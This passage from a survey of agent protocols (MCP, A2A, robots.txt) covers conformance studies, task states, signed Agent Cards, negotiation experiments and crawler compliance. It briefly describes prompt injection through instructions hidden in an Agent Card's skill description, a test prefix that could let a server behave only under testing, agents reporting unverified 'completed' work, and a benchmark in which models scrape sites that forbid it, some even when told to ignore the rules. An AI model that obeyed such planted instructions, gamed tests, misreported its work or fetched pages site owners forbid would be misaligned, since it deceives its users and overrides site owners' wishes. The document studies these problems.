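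The same servers handled a field more strictly when they had to use it. Sun and colleagues used a malformed identifier to request a resource, such as a document, from each one. Eleven did not support the request. Of the other 21, 15 rejected the identifier, five looked for the resource and reported that it was not found, and one accepted the request.

### Missing clauses in ten libraries

Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, had already examined all ten official libraries, using the June 2025 version of MCP. They divided that version into 275 clauses:

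| Type of clause | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MUST, in all circumstances | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST, in certain circumstances | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and other non-MUST clauses | 138 | 50.2% |

The program lists each library's functions, the calls between them and the conditions under which each call happens. A language model then uses the list to find the code for each clause and judges whether the library implements that clause.

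Under one clause, a server should announce changes to its tools. The TypeScript library sends this notice automatically. The Python library has a function that sends it, but the function for adding a tool does not call that function. Yang and colleagues count this as a missing clause, but a server built on the library may still comply because its developer can send the notice by hand. Conversely, a server may fail to send required messages even if its library can send all of them.

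Yang and colleagues report 1,270 missing clauses across the ten libraries, from 80 in the Go library to 211 in PHP's. The true count by their method is probably closer to 1,260, because their PHP figures add up to 284 clauses instead of 275, and elsewhere they give 202 missing clauses for that library.

To measure the method's errors, human reviewers checked 40 clauses from each library, 20 that the program had reported missing and 20 that it had not. Of the 200 clauses reported missing, 28 were present, and of the other 200, 27 were missing. Precision, the share of reports that were correct, averaged 86%, and recall, the share of missing clauses in the sample that the program caught, averaged 87%. The two kinds of error roughly cancel, so the total number of missing clauses may be about right even though many individual verdicts are wrong. Python's results were the least precise, with 7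 of the 20 reports mistaken.

Yang and colleagues blame the omissions mainly on MCP's many optional clauses, among which they count the conditional MUSTs. They argue that developers generally follow the mandatory rules and skip the rest, but their own figures don't support this. Optional clauses make up 78% of the omissions, but also 79% of the specification. The libraries omitted about 47% of the unconditional MUSTs and 46% of everything else. Some of the unconditional rules may be duties of the application and not the library, which would excuse some of those omissions, but there is little sign in these numbers that developers gave MUST more weight.

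The security conclusions are also less well supported than the counts of omissions. A second language-model step classified 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as potential risks, so it does almost nothing to separate dangerous omissions from harmless ones. The researchers submitted 26 reports to maintainers, who acknowledged 20. Maintainers gave top priority to a report about which access tokens a client may send, but low priority to one about letting users configure the frequency of "ping" messages, which check that the other side is still there.

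As the Ruby library shows, a pass rate can be a poor measure of how many clauses a library implements. Yang and colleagues reported that an early release lacked 167 of the 275 clauses. Model Context Protocol (2026) later announced that version 1.0 passed all the conformance tests. The developers may well have added most of the missing clauses in between, but the pass rate would be the same if they had added only those that the tests cover.

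### Broken rules and missing rules

A program may behave badly because it breaks a rule, or because the protocol has no rule against what it does. Only the first is a failure of compliance. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, separate the two in a study of five agent protocols, including MCP. They wrote 11 security principles, such as keeping a record of every operation, and classified each problem by what the protocol's own documents require:

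| Category | What the protocol requires | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| mandated | a MUST | software that fails does not conform |
| recommended | a SHOULD | software could be safer, but has not broken the standard |
| hardening | nothing on this point | the principle comes from Zheng and Zhang, and the protocol has no such rule |
| completeness | little or nothing on a whole area, such as how sessions end | the protocol itself is unfinished |

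MCP's documents say that servers MUST sanitise their tools' output, which means removing harmful content. Zheng and Zhang report that the official library does no sanitising, and they class this as a violation. MCP does not require a server to sign its list of tools, so an unsigned list does not violate the standard, and anyone who wants signatures to be required would need to propose a change to it.

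This distinction helps because maintainers can fix code that breaks a rule, while adding a missing rule needs agreement among everyone who uses the protocol. But a MUST is not always testable. There is no obvious test for whether a server has "sanitised" output that is ordinary English for a language model to read. The right treatment also depends on what the tool does, so a library can't easily provide it for the server.

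Zheng and Zhang turned each of the five protocols into a formal model and used a model checker to search for violations of the 11 principles. They found violations in 33 of the 55 combinations of protocol and principle. They also modelled five ways of connecting protocols through a shared intermediary, and 20 of the 21 security properties they checked in those models failed. Baldoni and colleagues had likewise found that two protocols that are each verifiable may not be verifiable when combined.

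Each of the 33 violations is a case in which a model of the protocol permits something that one of the principles forbids, not a faulty program. The total counts broken and missing rules together. Zheng and Zhang also ran 42 tests against real software but withheld the detailed findings so that developers could fix the problems first.

The three studies cannot be added together, because they used different versions of MCP and even counted its rules differently:

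| Study | MCP version | Rules counted |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Zhang | cites November 2024 | 37 |
| Yang and colleagues | June 2025 | 275 |
| Sun and colleagues | November 2025 | 485 |

The specification grew over this period, but not thirteenfold, so most of the difference must come from what each team counted as a rule. A claim that a library implements 90% of MCP's rules would mean little without a list of the rules counted.

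### The July 2026 version

None of the studies tested the version released on 28 July 2026, and some of their findings are now out of date. According to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the project removed ping messages, so their frequency no longer needs to be configurable. The project also deprecated sampling, which still works but should not be adopted in new software. It will remove the costPriority field when it removes sampling, no earlier than a year after the release.

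The largest change removes the handshake, in which clients and servers exchanged their versions and capabilities when they connected. Each request now carries this information.

This should make some rules easier to check. Sun and colleagues found one behavioural gap in elicitation, which can use a form or a web page. A server must not use a method that the client doesn't support, but the library checked only whether the client supported elicitation at all. To detect this violation under the old version, an observer needed the handshake, which showed which methods the client had declared, but under the new version a single request and the server's reply are enough. An observer who arrives late or has lost the start of the message record can therefore still detect it.

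The project also turned one recommendation into a requirement. A server may now send a client a request only while processing one from that client. Describing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) explained that users would therefore never get an unexpected prompt. A client that receives a request at any other time can now treat it as a violation rather than only bad practice.

The Python library's developers have also changed how they translate the schema. A script now generates message definitions, documented in Model Context Protocol's *v2025_11_25*, from the machine-readable schema. Nobody has to copy those limits by hand and risk forgetting one, though a script can drop one too.

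### The case for tolerating errors

MCP became popular while its libraries left hundreds of the specification's clauses unimplemented. This supports the objection that agents don't need compliance checks if they tolerate each other's mistakes, as internet software has long done.

A 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, the rules for carrying data between networks, advised that an implementation be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior", because people might interpret the specification differently despite the effort to make it explicit. Engineers call this advice the robustness principle.

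That reason still holds. Two careful developers can read the same sentence differently, and if each program rejected everything its developer had not expected, programs written in good faith would often fail to communicate. A standards body that tried to remove every ambiguity first would publish much later and still miss some. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, criticise the principle but concede that a deployed protocol is far more useful than a perfect specification.

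They also describe a case in which strictness was the wrong rule. Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which routes they can offer. Routers sometimes pass on information without checking it, so an invalid value can travel far from its source. The standard required a router that received an invalid update to reset its whole connection with the sender. Many routers instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and the IETF later made that practice a rule.

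Similarly, refusing the lawyer's order because the assistant's icon had a malformed address would leave the lawyer without a book and make nobody safer.

### The reply in RFC 9413

Thomson and Schinazi wrote their reply for the Internet Architecture Board, which published it as RFC 9413. They agree that software has to survive bugs and attacks, but they object to silently accepting input that the specification does not provide for.

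They argue that the consequences build up over time. A new program with a mistake fails at once if the existing programs are strict, and its developer fixes it. If the existing programs are lenient, the new one works, and its developer may never learn of the mistake. Once enough programs contain the mistake, everyone else has to accommodate it. The programs already in use then become the real standard, and developers of new programs have to discover their quirks by trial and error.

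TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, acquired a quirk of this kind. Its opening message can contain optional extensions in any order, but some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last extension was empty. Web client developers could not get all those servers fixed, so they had to make sure the last extension was never empty.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend specifying how to handle errors, reporting them clearly to whoever caused them, and updating both the specification and the software when problems appear. A protocol can still be flexible if it defines the flexibility exactly. MCP's July 2026 version does this in places. Every result must now include a field that marks it as complete or as needing more input, but if an older server omits the field, the client must treat the result as complete. Servers must also reject a web request whose headers name a different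 operation from its body.

This approach works only for software that people can update. Strict checks must also be common enough that new developers encounter them, because a single strict program among lenient ones mostly loses users. The Board's approval was not unanimous, and some engineers doubted that the advice applied in every situation.

### What the MCP findings add

The Python and TypeScript libraries tolerate different mistakes. Of the 22 distinct format gaps that Sun and colleagues found, 17 occur in only one of the two. Suppose a developer thinks that costPriority is a percentage and writes a server that sends 50. The request succeeds with a host built on the Python library but fails with one built on the TypeScript library. A developer who tested only with Python will reasonably suspect the TypeScript host. If many servers made the same mistake, the TypeScript library's maintainers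 would come under pressure to drop a correct check, as Thomson and Schinazi's account predicts.

MCP is well placed to avoid this. Most deployments rely on a handful of libraries to implement its rules, so adding a check to one library can correct thousands of programs when their developers next update. Carleton (2026), one of the protocol's maintainers, has also announced a hosted service for people to test their deployed clients and servers. MCP is still young enough to benefit from Thomson and Schinazi's advice that early implementations have the strongest duty to follow a specification closely, because later ones will copy what they accept.

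So far, however, the damage is mostly predicted, and none of the three studies reports two deployed programs failing to work together because of a gap. The results for the public servers suggest that developers often check the values they rely on and ignore the rest, which is a sensible kind of tolerance. MCP's growth is evidence against the strongest form of Venkatraman and Singh's argument, because it shows that a protocol can be very useful while much of its software falls short of the specification.

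Part of the explanation may be that MCP's users are less varied than the agents Venkatraman and Singh had in mind. Two programs built on the same library will usually understand each other even where both depart from the specification, because they depart from it in the same way. Interoperation through shared code gives little help to a developer who implements the protocol from the specification alone.

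Tolerance also works best for errors of form, which a recipient can often ignore or repair. If the bookseller's server replies "order placed" in a valid message but the book never arrives, the lawyer's assistant has no malformed field to tolerate or reject. The server would pass the official suite, and MCPGuard would find no fault in the server's library.

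## The Agent2Agent protocol: valid messages and unchecked task results

Agents can hand each other whole pieces of work, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how they do this. Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it two months later to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) describes it as the first stable version. In August A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and companies use it in supply chains and financial services.

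### One delegated task

Suppose the law firm wants a list of every appeal court decision from 2025 that cites its contracts handbook. Its agent delegates the work to an agent run by a legal research company. In A2A's terms, the firm's agent is the client and the research company's agent is the server. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes how such an exchange works. Here it would go as follows:

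1. The client fetches the server's Agent Card, a public file at a fixed web address. The card gives the agent's name, its skills, the ways to connect to it and how to log in.
2. The client sends a message with the request in plain English.
3. The server creates a task, gives it an ID and reports its state as "submitted", then "working".
4. The server needs to know which edition the firm means, so it changes the state to "input required". The client replies with the same task ID, and the work resumes.
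5. The server attaches an artifact, which is A2A's word for the output of a task. Here it is a list of 14 decisions.
6. The server changes the state to "completed".

The client can ask for the state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the server an address to send them to. A task has one of nine states:

| States | Meaning |
|---|---|
| submitted, working | the server has the task |
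| input required, authorisation required | the server is waiting for information, a credential or an approval |
| completed, failed, cancelled, rejected | the task is over |
| unspecified | a default value that software needs |

*Life of a Task* explains that a finished task cannot restart. If the firm notices that the list omits a decision, it has to start a new task that refers to the old one, which remains "completed".

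The firm never learns how the research company's agent did the work. It may have searched a database, asked a human researcher or had a language model write a list from memory. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this opaque execution and lists it among the protocol's guiding principles. Agents work together using what they declare and exchange, without sharing their plans or tools. This allows companies with different software and trade secrets to cooperate, but the client can judge the server only by its public conduct, which is the situation Venkatraman and Singh described in 1999.

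### Agent Cards and their signatures

The card tells the client where to send its work, so a forged card can do a lot of damage. In the second part of the guide, Ghumare describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address. Attackers can also hide instructions in the description of a skill, because the client's language model may read it.

Version 1.0 specifies how to sign cards. The card's owner puts it in a standard form, with fixed spacing and a fixed order of fields, and signs the result. The client rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature, so it can detect even a one-character change. But a fraudster can write a new card and sign it with a new key, so the client still has to decide whether to trust the key's owner.

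A signed card can also be untrue. The research company might list "legal research" as a skill, with a few tags and sample requests, but A2A does not define what an agent with that skill must be able to do. The signature would at least make it hard for the company to deny later that it advertised the skill.

### The Technology Compatibility Kit

A2A has an official test suite for servers. A2A Project's *A2A Protocol Technology Compatibility Kit (TCK)* divides the tests into five groups:

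| Group | What the tests cover | If a server fails |
|---|---|---|
| mandatory | message format, required card fields, sending a message, fetching and cancelling a task | it does not comply with A2A |
| capabilities | features that the card declares, such as live updates | the card advertises something false |
| transport equivalence | the same behaviour over every declared way of connecting | it does not comply, if it declares more than one |
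| quality | simultaneous requests, unusual characters, recovery from errors | it still complies |
| features | optional extras | it still complies |

The capability tests check part of the card. If a card declares live updates, for example, the kit tests whether the server sends them. But the grading is more lenient than it looks in the table. A server can earn the grade "recommended", which the project describes as production-ready, while failing a test for a feature it advertises, because the grade requires passing every mandatory test but only 85% of the capability tests and 75% of the quality tests.

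The kit also needs the server's cooperation to test whether a client can reconnect to a running task. It sends a message whose ID starts with a special prefix, and the server must keep that task running for at least four seconds by default. This is practical, but a dishonest developer could use the prefix to recognise the test and follow the protocol only during testing.

None of the mandatory tests concern the quality of the work. An agent that answered every legal question with "hello" could pass them all.

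A month after the release of version 1.0, the kit's documentation still described tests for version 0.3. A guide on SkillsMP describes a newer edition that reports a pass or failure for each requirement.

### Sixty-five published cards

In *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, Lane (2026), who writes the site API Evangelist, surveyed the Agent Cards that companies had put online. Lane used a script to request a card from every web host in a catalogue of companies that offer APIs, trying both the current standard address and the one A2A used before version 0.3.

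| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| hosts in the catalogue | 22,341 |
| hosts that answered | 20,185 |
| providers serving a card | 65 |
| cards that passed every structural check | 10 |
| cards with only minor omissions | 14 |
| cards that failed a hard structural check | 41 |

Among the hosts that answered, 0.32% had a card. Lane gives the figure for reachable hosts as 0.29%, but that is the share of all hosts.

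The sample is large but unusual, because the catalogue lists documentation sites and developer portals as separate hosts, and many of these have no reason to run an agent. The script also missed cards at other addresses. Vectara's *A2A Protocol* describes a version 1.0 card outside the two folders that Lane tried. Companies can also exchange cards privately. The survey is therefore a reasonable measure of how often API companies publicly advertise an A2A agent, but a poor one of how much anyone uses A2A. A much smaller check, published on the personal site veda.ng, found no cards on 28 large companies' domains.

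Lane examined the cards, not the agents behind them, and a correct card may not lead to an A2A agent. Two of the ten cards that passed, from the software company Pydantic and the concert archive Phish.in, point to MCP servers. Three others also describe MCP servers. Lane concludes that companies want a standard way to advertise what their software can do, and that they use the card for this even if they do not use the protocol.

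*a2a-compliance* (UltraSkye, 2026), the documentation for a testing tool, makes a more pessimistic claim about the agents themselves. It states that A2A's maintainers reported real-world compliance as "near zero", citing issue 1755 in the protocol's public code repository, but does not say who measured this, how many agents they tested or what counted as compliant. Anyone can open an issue there, and UltraSkye uses the claim to explain why people need the tool. The claim is weak evidence compared with Lane's survey, which at least gives counts and a repeatable method.

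### Version drift and ordinary mistakes

Lane's results look like evidence of carelessness, but many of the failures may be due to changes in the standard. The survey seems to have been caught out by one of these changes itself:

| Information on the card | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 | What Lane's checks expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| where to connect | "url" and "additionalInterfaces" | "supportedInterfaces" | the version 0.3 fields |
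| protocol version | once for the whole card | once for each way of connecting | once for the whole card |

Lane says the checks are for version 1.0, but counts the field "supportedInterfaces" as an error, although Google Cloud's *AgentCard* lists it as required. Lane also reports eight cards without a "url" and 40 without a protocol version, and some of these may be correct version 1.0 cards. If Lane applied the checks consistently, none of the ten passing cards has "supportedInterfaces", so all ten would fail version 1.0. The survey therefore doesn't show how many companies follow the current standard.

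Some cards had errors under both versions. Twelve cards gave their skills in something other than a list, and one had no name. At least 12 of the 65 providers (18%) therefore made a mistake that version changes do not explain.

Fifteen providers still used the old address, which A2A abandoned in July 2025. They may have published a correct card and then never updated it. A current client will not find the card, so to the client these providers look the same as companies that never published one.

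Providers also had little time to update. The official JavaScript library reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, a week before Lane published the survey. According to Quarkus, the first 1.0 release of the Java library, an early test version, deliberately dropped compatibility with version 0.3. A server can avoid the problem by offering both versions, as the card in Ghumare's guide does.

Lane blames the lack of feedback. A company could publish a card without learning whether a client could read it. That explanation seems right for both kinds of failure, and a validator that ran whenever someone published a card would catch most of these failures.

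### What the law firm can check

The firm's client can check the form of each message by itself. For example, a version 0.3 server reports a task's state as "working", while a version 1.0 server must send "TASK_STATE_WORKING". A client that receives the old value in a version 1.0 conversation can detect that the server has broken the format.

The firm can also check much of the message order. A stream of updates about a task must start with the task itself and end when the task reaches a final state. But the client's record may have gaps, because a client that loses its connection can miss status messages, and the server decides which messages to keep in the task's history. If the client has asked for notifications, the server must try to deliver them, but it may give up after repeated failures. A missing update therefore doesn't prove that the server never sent it. The firm can keep its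 own log, but A2A does not require signed messages, so the research company could dispute what the log contains.

The record is least useful for checking promises. The update that ends the task can contain only a task ID, another ID that groups related tasks, and the state "completed". The server could send the same message whether the list of decisions was complete and accurate, missing half the decisions, or invented by a language model. The server might not even attach a list, because the specification only recommends putting results in artifacts.

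"Completed" is therefore the server's unverified claim about its own work, much as FIPA's "inform" reports the sender's belief. The claim about the list is easier to test than a claim about belief, because court decisions are public, but the evidence has to come from outside the message record.

### The task as a commitment

Written as a commitment, the research company's promise might be:

C(research company, law firm, fee paid, complete list delivered by Friday)

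An A2A record contains only some of the information needed to judge it:

| Needed to judge the promise | What A2A provides |
|---|---|
| who owes it | the server's card, if the client trusts the signature |
| who is owed it | the client's login |
| what the firm must do first | no standard field, and payment happens outside A2A |
| what counts as a complete list | the request, in free text |
| when it is due | no standard field |
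| whether the company has kept the promise | the server's statement that the task is complete |
| whether the firm accepts the result | no standard state |

The company may not even have promised anything. The state "working" means that the server has started the task, but A2A does not then oblige the company to deliver a result. The server can later change the state to "failed" without breaking any rule. The firm can ask to cancel the task, but A2A does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

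In the fish market, the auctioneer could see whether B1's money had arrived. The firm cannot see whether its list is complete. It can look up the 14 decisions and discover any that do not exist, but to find a missing one it would have to search again, and it would not have delegated the search if it could easily do it itself.

The firm and the company could agree on a test in advance. For instance, they could require the list to contain every 2025 appeal decision that a search for the handbook's title returns in a named public database. A third party could then settle a dispute by running the search. This test would be slightly narrower than what the firm wants, because it could miss decisions that cite the handbook only by its author's name, but it would give both sides the same definition of "complete".

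### Using other agents to check the result

Developers can build checks on top of A2A. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A*, did so for a system that turns a plain-English description into a formal software design:

1. An agent drafts the design.
2. A supervising agent runs a parser on the draft to find errors of syntax.
3. If there are none, another supervising agent asks a language model whether the draft fits the description.
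4. If either supervisor objects, a coordinating agent sends the comments back and asks for a new draft, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The coordinating agent reports success only after both supervisors, a parser and a language model, have approved the draft. Their approval is much better evidence for the user than the drafting agent's own claim. The parser is the more reliable supervisor, because a draft either follows the grammar or does not. The language-model supervisor may miss the drafting agent's errors, because both used qwen2.5-coder.

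The law firm could similarly hire another research company to check the list. That company's "completed" status would be as hard to trust as the first, but if it found a decision missing from the original list, the firm could look the decision up. The firm would pay for the research twice, though, and two matching lists could both be incomplete.

### What A2A cannot express about group decisions

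Tasks can also go wrong when several agents have to make a decision together. In *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five protocols in June 2026 on their support for such decisions. They checked for six features: rules for joining a group, structured debate, voting, a record of minority views, referral to a human, and a log that nobody can secretly alter. Each protocol got two points for every feature it fully supported and one for every feature it partially supported.

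A2A scored 1 out of 12 because its Agent Cards partly serve as a membership list. MCP also scored 1, and no protocol scored more than 2. Kang and Diponegoro imagine five agents deciding whether a system design meets a company's compliance rules. A2A could carry a message in which one agent votes against the design, but it has no standard way to recognise the message as a vote, check that the agent was entitled to vote, or count the vote.

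The low score does not measure how well A2A handles ordinary tasks. A protocol could score 12 and still let an agent falsely report that its work was complete. It also seems harsh that Kang and Diponegoro give A2A no points for referral to a human, since a server can pause a task in the "authorisation required" state until someone approves an action. A2A does not say when a server must do this, but having the option seems to fit their definition of partial support.

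A2A has an official extension, called Traceability, that attaches IDs so that developers can follow a request from one agent to another, but the extension doesn't stop either side from changing its records afterwards. If the law firm and the research company produced different histories of the task, A2A would give a third party no way to tell which was genuine.

### Language models that negotiate

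Unlike most delegated tasks, a negotiation can have a known best result, so researchers can measure how far agents fall short of it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. Each unit of A was worth 2 points to one agent and 1 point to the other, and the values for B were reversed. If each agent takes all of the good it prefers, they get 200 points each, or 400 together. If they split both goods evenly, they get 300 together, 75% of the best possible result.

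The study tested two fairly small models under three conditions, with 30 negotiations in each. In the first, the agents simply talked. In the second, they had to use a fixed message format, with separate messages for offering, accepting and leaving. In the third, a program also checked every message before delivery. It rejected messages that broke a rule, for example by changing the deadline, and returned them to the sender. It flagged but still delivered suspicious offers, such as one that was worse for the sender than its previous offer.

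| Model | Condition | Reached a deal | Average share of the best result | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | conversation | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed format and check | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
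| Llama 4 Scout | fixed format and check | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The averages and standard deviations cover only the negotiations that ended in a deal. These deals were 17% to 25% worse than the best possible one, and the smaller model did little better than an even split.

The check barely changed the average, which rose by 2.4 points for one model and fell by 0.7 for the other. With 30 negotiations per condition, both changes could easily be chance. Albayaydh and Zhao emphasize the drop in the standard deviation more, which they say occurred in both models. The drop is convincing for Llama 3.1, but for Llama 4 Scout it is small enough to be chance too.

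The fixed format's separate "accept" message largely removes doubt about whether two agents have agreed, a benefit that the averages don't show. In the conversations with Llama 3.1, the researchers' software counted three failures out of 30, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that two of the three had ended in real agreements. The software had missed them because the agents did not put the word "ACCEPT" where the software looked for it. The true success rate was therefore about 97%. If software with the full transcript can miss agreements, a client and server that talk in free text may well disagree about whether they have one.

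Albayaydh and Zhao also ran auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so an agent can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to it. The item went to the right agent in all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value of 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. The researchers could check this because they had written the value into the agent's instructions, but an auctioneer on the internet who received a bid of 85 couldn't tell whether it was truthful.

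In a third experiment, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves and reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute this low rate partly to how they set up the test.

These results reflect the two small models more than A2A. The paper's sample code passes messages directly between the models, without an A2A server, and stronger models might well bargain better. The check's limits are more general. It can reject an offer with the wrong turn number, but if a seller's agent falsely claims to have another buyer, the message is still valid and the check accepts it.

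### The case for extensions and contracts

A2A's designers can reply that a general protocol should not define good work. The same messages may carry legal research, a delivery route or software, and a test of whether a list of court decisions is complete would not help judge a route. A protocol that covered every subject would be very large, and A2A is already demanding to implement. Predoaia and colleagues needed 51% more code to build their system with A2A than with MCP.

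A2A instead allows extensions, which a server lists on its card. The server can mark an extension as required and must then refuse clients that do not support it. The research company could use an extension that requires every result to list the databases searched and the search date. Albayaydh and Zhao propose turning their negotiation formats into an extension too.

Companies can also sign an ordinary contract before their agents exchange messages. The firm and the research company could agree on a deadline, an acceptable error rate and a refund. A court could enforce those terms, so A2A would not need a way to assess legal research.

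This is a good argument for keeping the details of each subject out of the protocol, but a weaker one for leaving out deadlines and acceptance, which matter in almost every kind of paid work. A2A could have a standard field for a result's due date and a way for the client to accept or dispute the result, without defining what the result should contain.

Extensions also help only if both sides use the same ones. If every research company invented its own, the firm's agent would have to support each one, and A2A could split into dialects as KQML did. Kang and Diponegoro found four official example extensions in June 2026, and none covered how agents govern themselves as a group.

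Contracts work best between companies that already know each other. Most companies may now be using A2A with such partners, which would explain why the protocol has 150 backers but Lane found only 65 public cards. A firm that discovers a research agent through its card has no such contract, and a "completed" status means only that the server has marked the task as finished.

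## robots.txt: a protocol that relies on voluntary compliance

Search engines, AI companies and AI assistants also send programs to the bookseller's website to read its pages rather than buy anything. The bookseller has no contract with any of these senders, but it can use a public file called robots.txt to state which pages the programs should leave alone. Martijn Koster proposed the idea in 1994, after automated visitors overwhelmed his own website, and the IETF published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that 94% of 12 million websites had the file in July 2025. Robots.txt is far more widely used than FIPA's language ever was, but it has no way to enforce compliance.

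### How the file works

RFC 9309 calls the visiting programs crawlers. A small file for the bookseller might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /samples/
Allow: /samples/free/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Each group of rules starts with a crawler's name, and the asterisk covers every crawler without a group of its own. GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data, may not fetch any page here. A crawler called ExampleBot has no group of its own, so the first group applies to it. It may fetch the catalogue, which no rule covers, but not /samples/handbook.html. The address /samples/free/chapter1.html matches both the Disallow and Allow lines. The Allow line takes precedence because it is the longer match, so ExampleBot may fetch that page.

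Under the robots.txt standard, *RFC 9309* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues), a crawler that finds a group of rules under its own name ignores the general group. Site owners can easily overlook this. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues) illustrates the format with a file that closes /private/, /admin/ and /login/ to crawlers in general but has a separate group for "BadBot" that closes only /private. A BadBot that followed the standard could therefore fetch the admin and login pages.

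If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may fetch everything. If the server fails when a crawler requests the file, the crawler must assume that everything is forbidden. Crawlers may save a copy of the rules but should not normally use it for more than 24 hours.

RFC 9309 uses the keyword MUST for many of these rules, but says that crawlers "are requested to honor" them and that they are "not a form of access authorization". Unless the bookseller blocks access separately, its server will return a disallowed page to anyone who requests it. The RFC recommends access controls, such as a login, for private pages, and warns that a Disallow line reveals where those pages are.

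### What a server log shows

In one respect, compliance with robots.txt is easier to check than B1's promise to pay for its fish. A single forbidden request breaks the rules, so the bookseller doesn't have to wait for a deadline, and its server records every request. The hard part is working out who made the request. Here is part of an imaginary log:

| Time | Address | Name given | Page requested | What the bookseller can conclude |
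|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | 192.0.2.10 | ExampleBot | /robots.txt | the visitor has received the rules |
| 09:00:01 | 192.0.2.10 | ExampleBot | /catalogue/ | the request is allowed |
| 09:05:12 | 198.51.100.7 | GPTBot | /catalogue/ | GPTBot broke the rules, or another program used its name |
| 09:07:40 | 203.0.113.25 | Chrome on a Mac | /samples/handbook.html | a person read a sample, or a crawler broke the rules |

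The name comes from the User-Agent header, which the visiting program fills in itself. The bookseller can check whether the GPTBot request came from an address that OpenAI publishes for GPTBot. If it didn't, the visitor was probably an impostor. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research that found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some of the violations to impostors.

The log doesn't record what happens to a page after it is fetched. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put unique codes in their test pages to trace where the contents went. The search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all answered one customer's question from a copy they had fetched for another, without a new request. One line in the bookseller's log may therefore correspond to one answer or thousands. The bookseller also cannot see whether a company has used a page to train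 a model. As *terms.txt* (2026) points out, the robots.txt format cannot distinguish training from indexing or answering a live question. A site can only name separate crawlers and trust their operators to use each one for its stated purpose.

### Which AI crawlers follow the rules

Researchers can avoid most of the identity problem by setting up their own websites and asking AI services about pages that nobody else knows about. Chen and colleagues did this between September and November 2026, using a different web address for each service. Claude-User, which fetches pages when someone asks Anthropic's Claude a question, made 99.9% of its page requests within an hour after requesting robots.txt. ChatGPT-User, its OpenAI counterpart, never requested the file, and the researchers could not attribute any robots.txt requests to xAI.

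The researchers conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. This is probably right, but their test sites allowed all access, so no fetcher could have broken a rule. xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser, so the researchers could not have recognised a request for robots.txt from it. OpenAI could in principle get the rules through another of its crawlers.

Tests in which robots.txt forbade access have given conflicting results for ChatGPT-User. In research published in 2025, Cui and colleagues found it fetching forbidden pages from their server, although OpenAI then promised in its documentation that it would comply. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and sells them protection against bots, got the opposite result that August. Its *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-User read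 robots.txt and stopped. On 9 December, OpenAI removed its promise, according to PPC Land. OpenAI now states in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates each visit, so site owners have little reason to keep relying on Cloudflare's result.

Search Engine World gave 12 AI assistants the address of a page that robots.txt disallowed, and only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch it. This was a single round of manual tests on one site.

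The evidence on crawlers that collect training data is somewhat better. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites research in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, followed the rules. Cui and colleagues found that commercial models had memorised 382 of 2,622 test sentences, including some from sites that forbid AI crawlers, but the models could have learned those sentences from copies on other sites or from Common Crawl. In 5,880 cases, a site's rules for an AI company's crawler conflicted with its rules for Common Crawl's.

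Web-wide figures come mainly from TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access and so has a financial interest in the results. According to TinyFish, TollBit found that the share of bots ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to nearly 13% in mid-2025. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which scrapers were less likely to comply with stricter rules. If that is generally true, robots.txt is least effective for the sites that most want to keep crawlers out.

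### Agents that a user tells to scrape

An agent may also fetch pages with a general-purpose tool instead of its vendor's crawler. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gave six models such a tool and told them to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. An agent counted as compliant if it fetched no content from the site.

| Model | Plain request | Rules included, with a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
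|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.2 | 11% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 13.8% | 1.7% |

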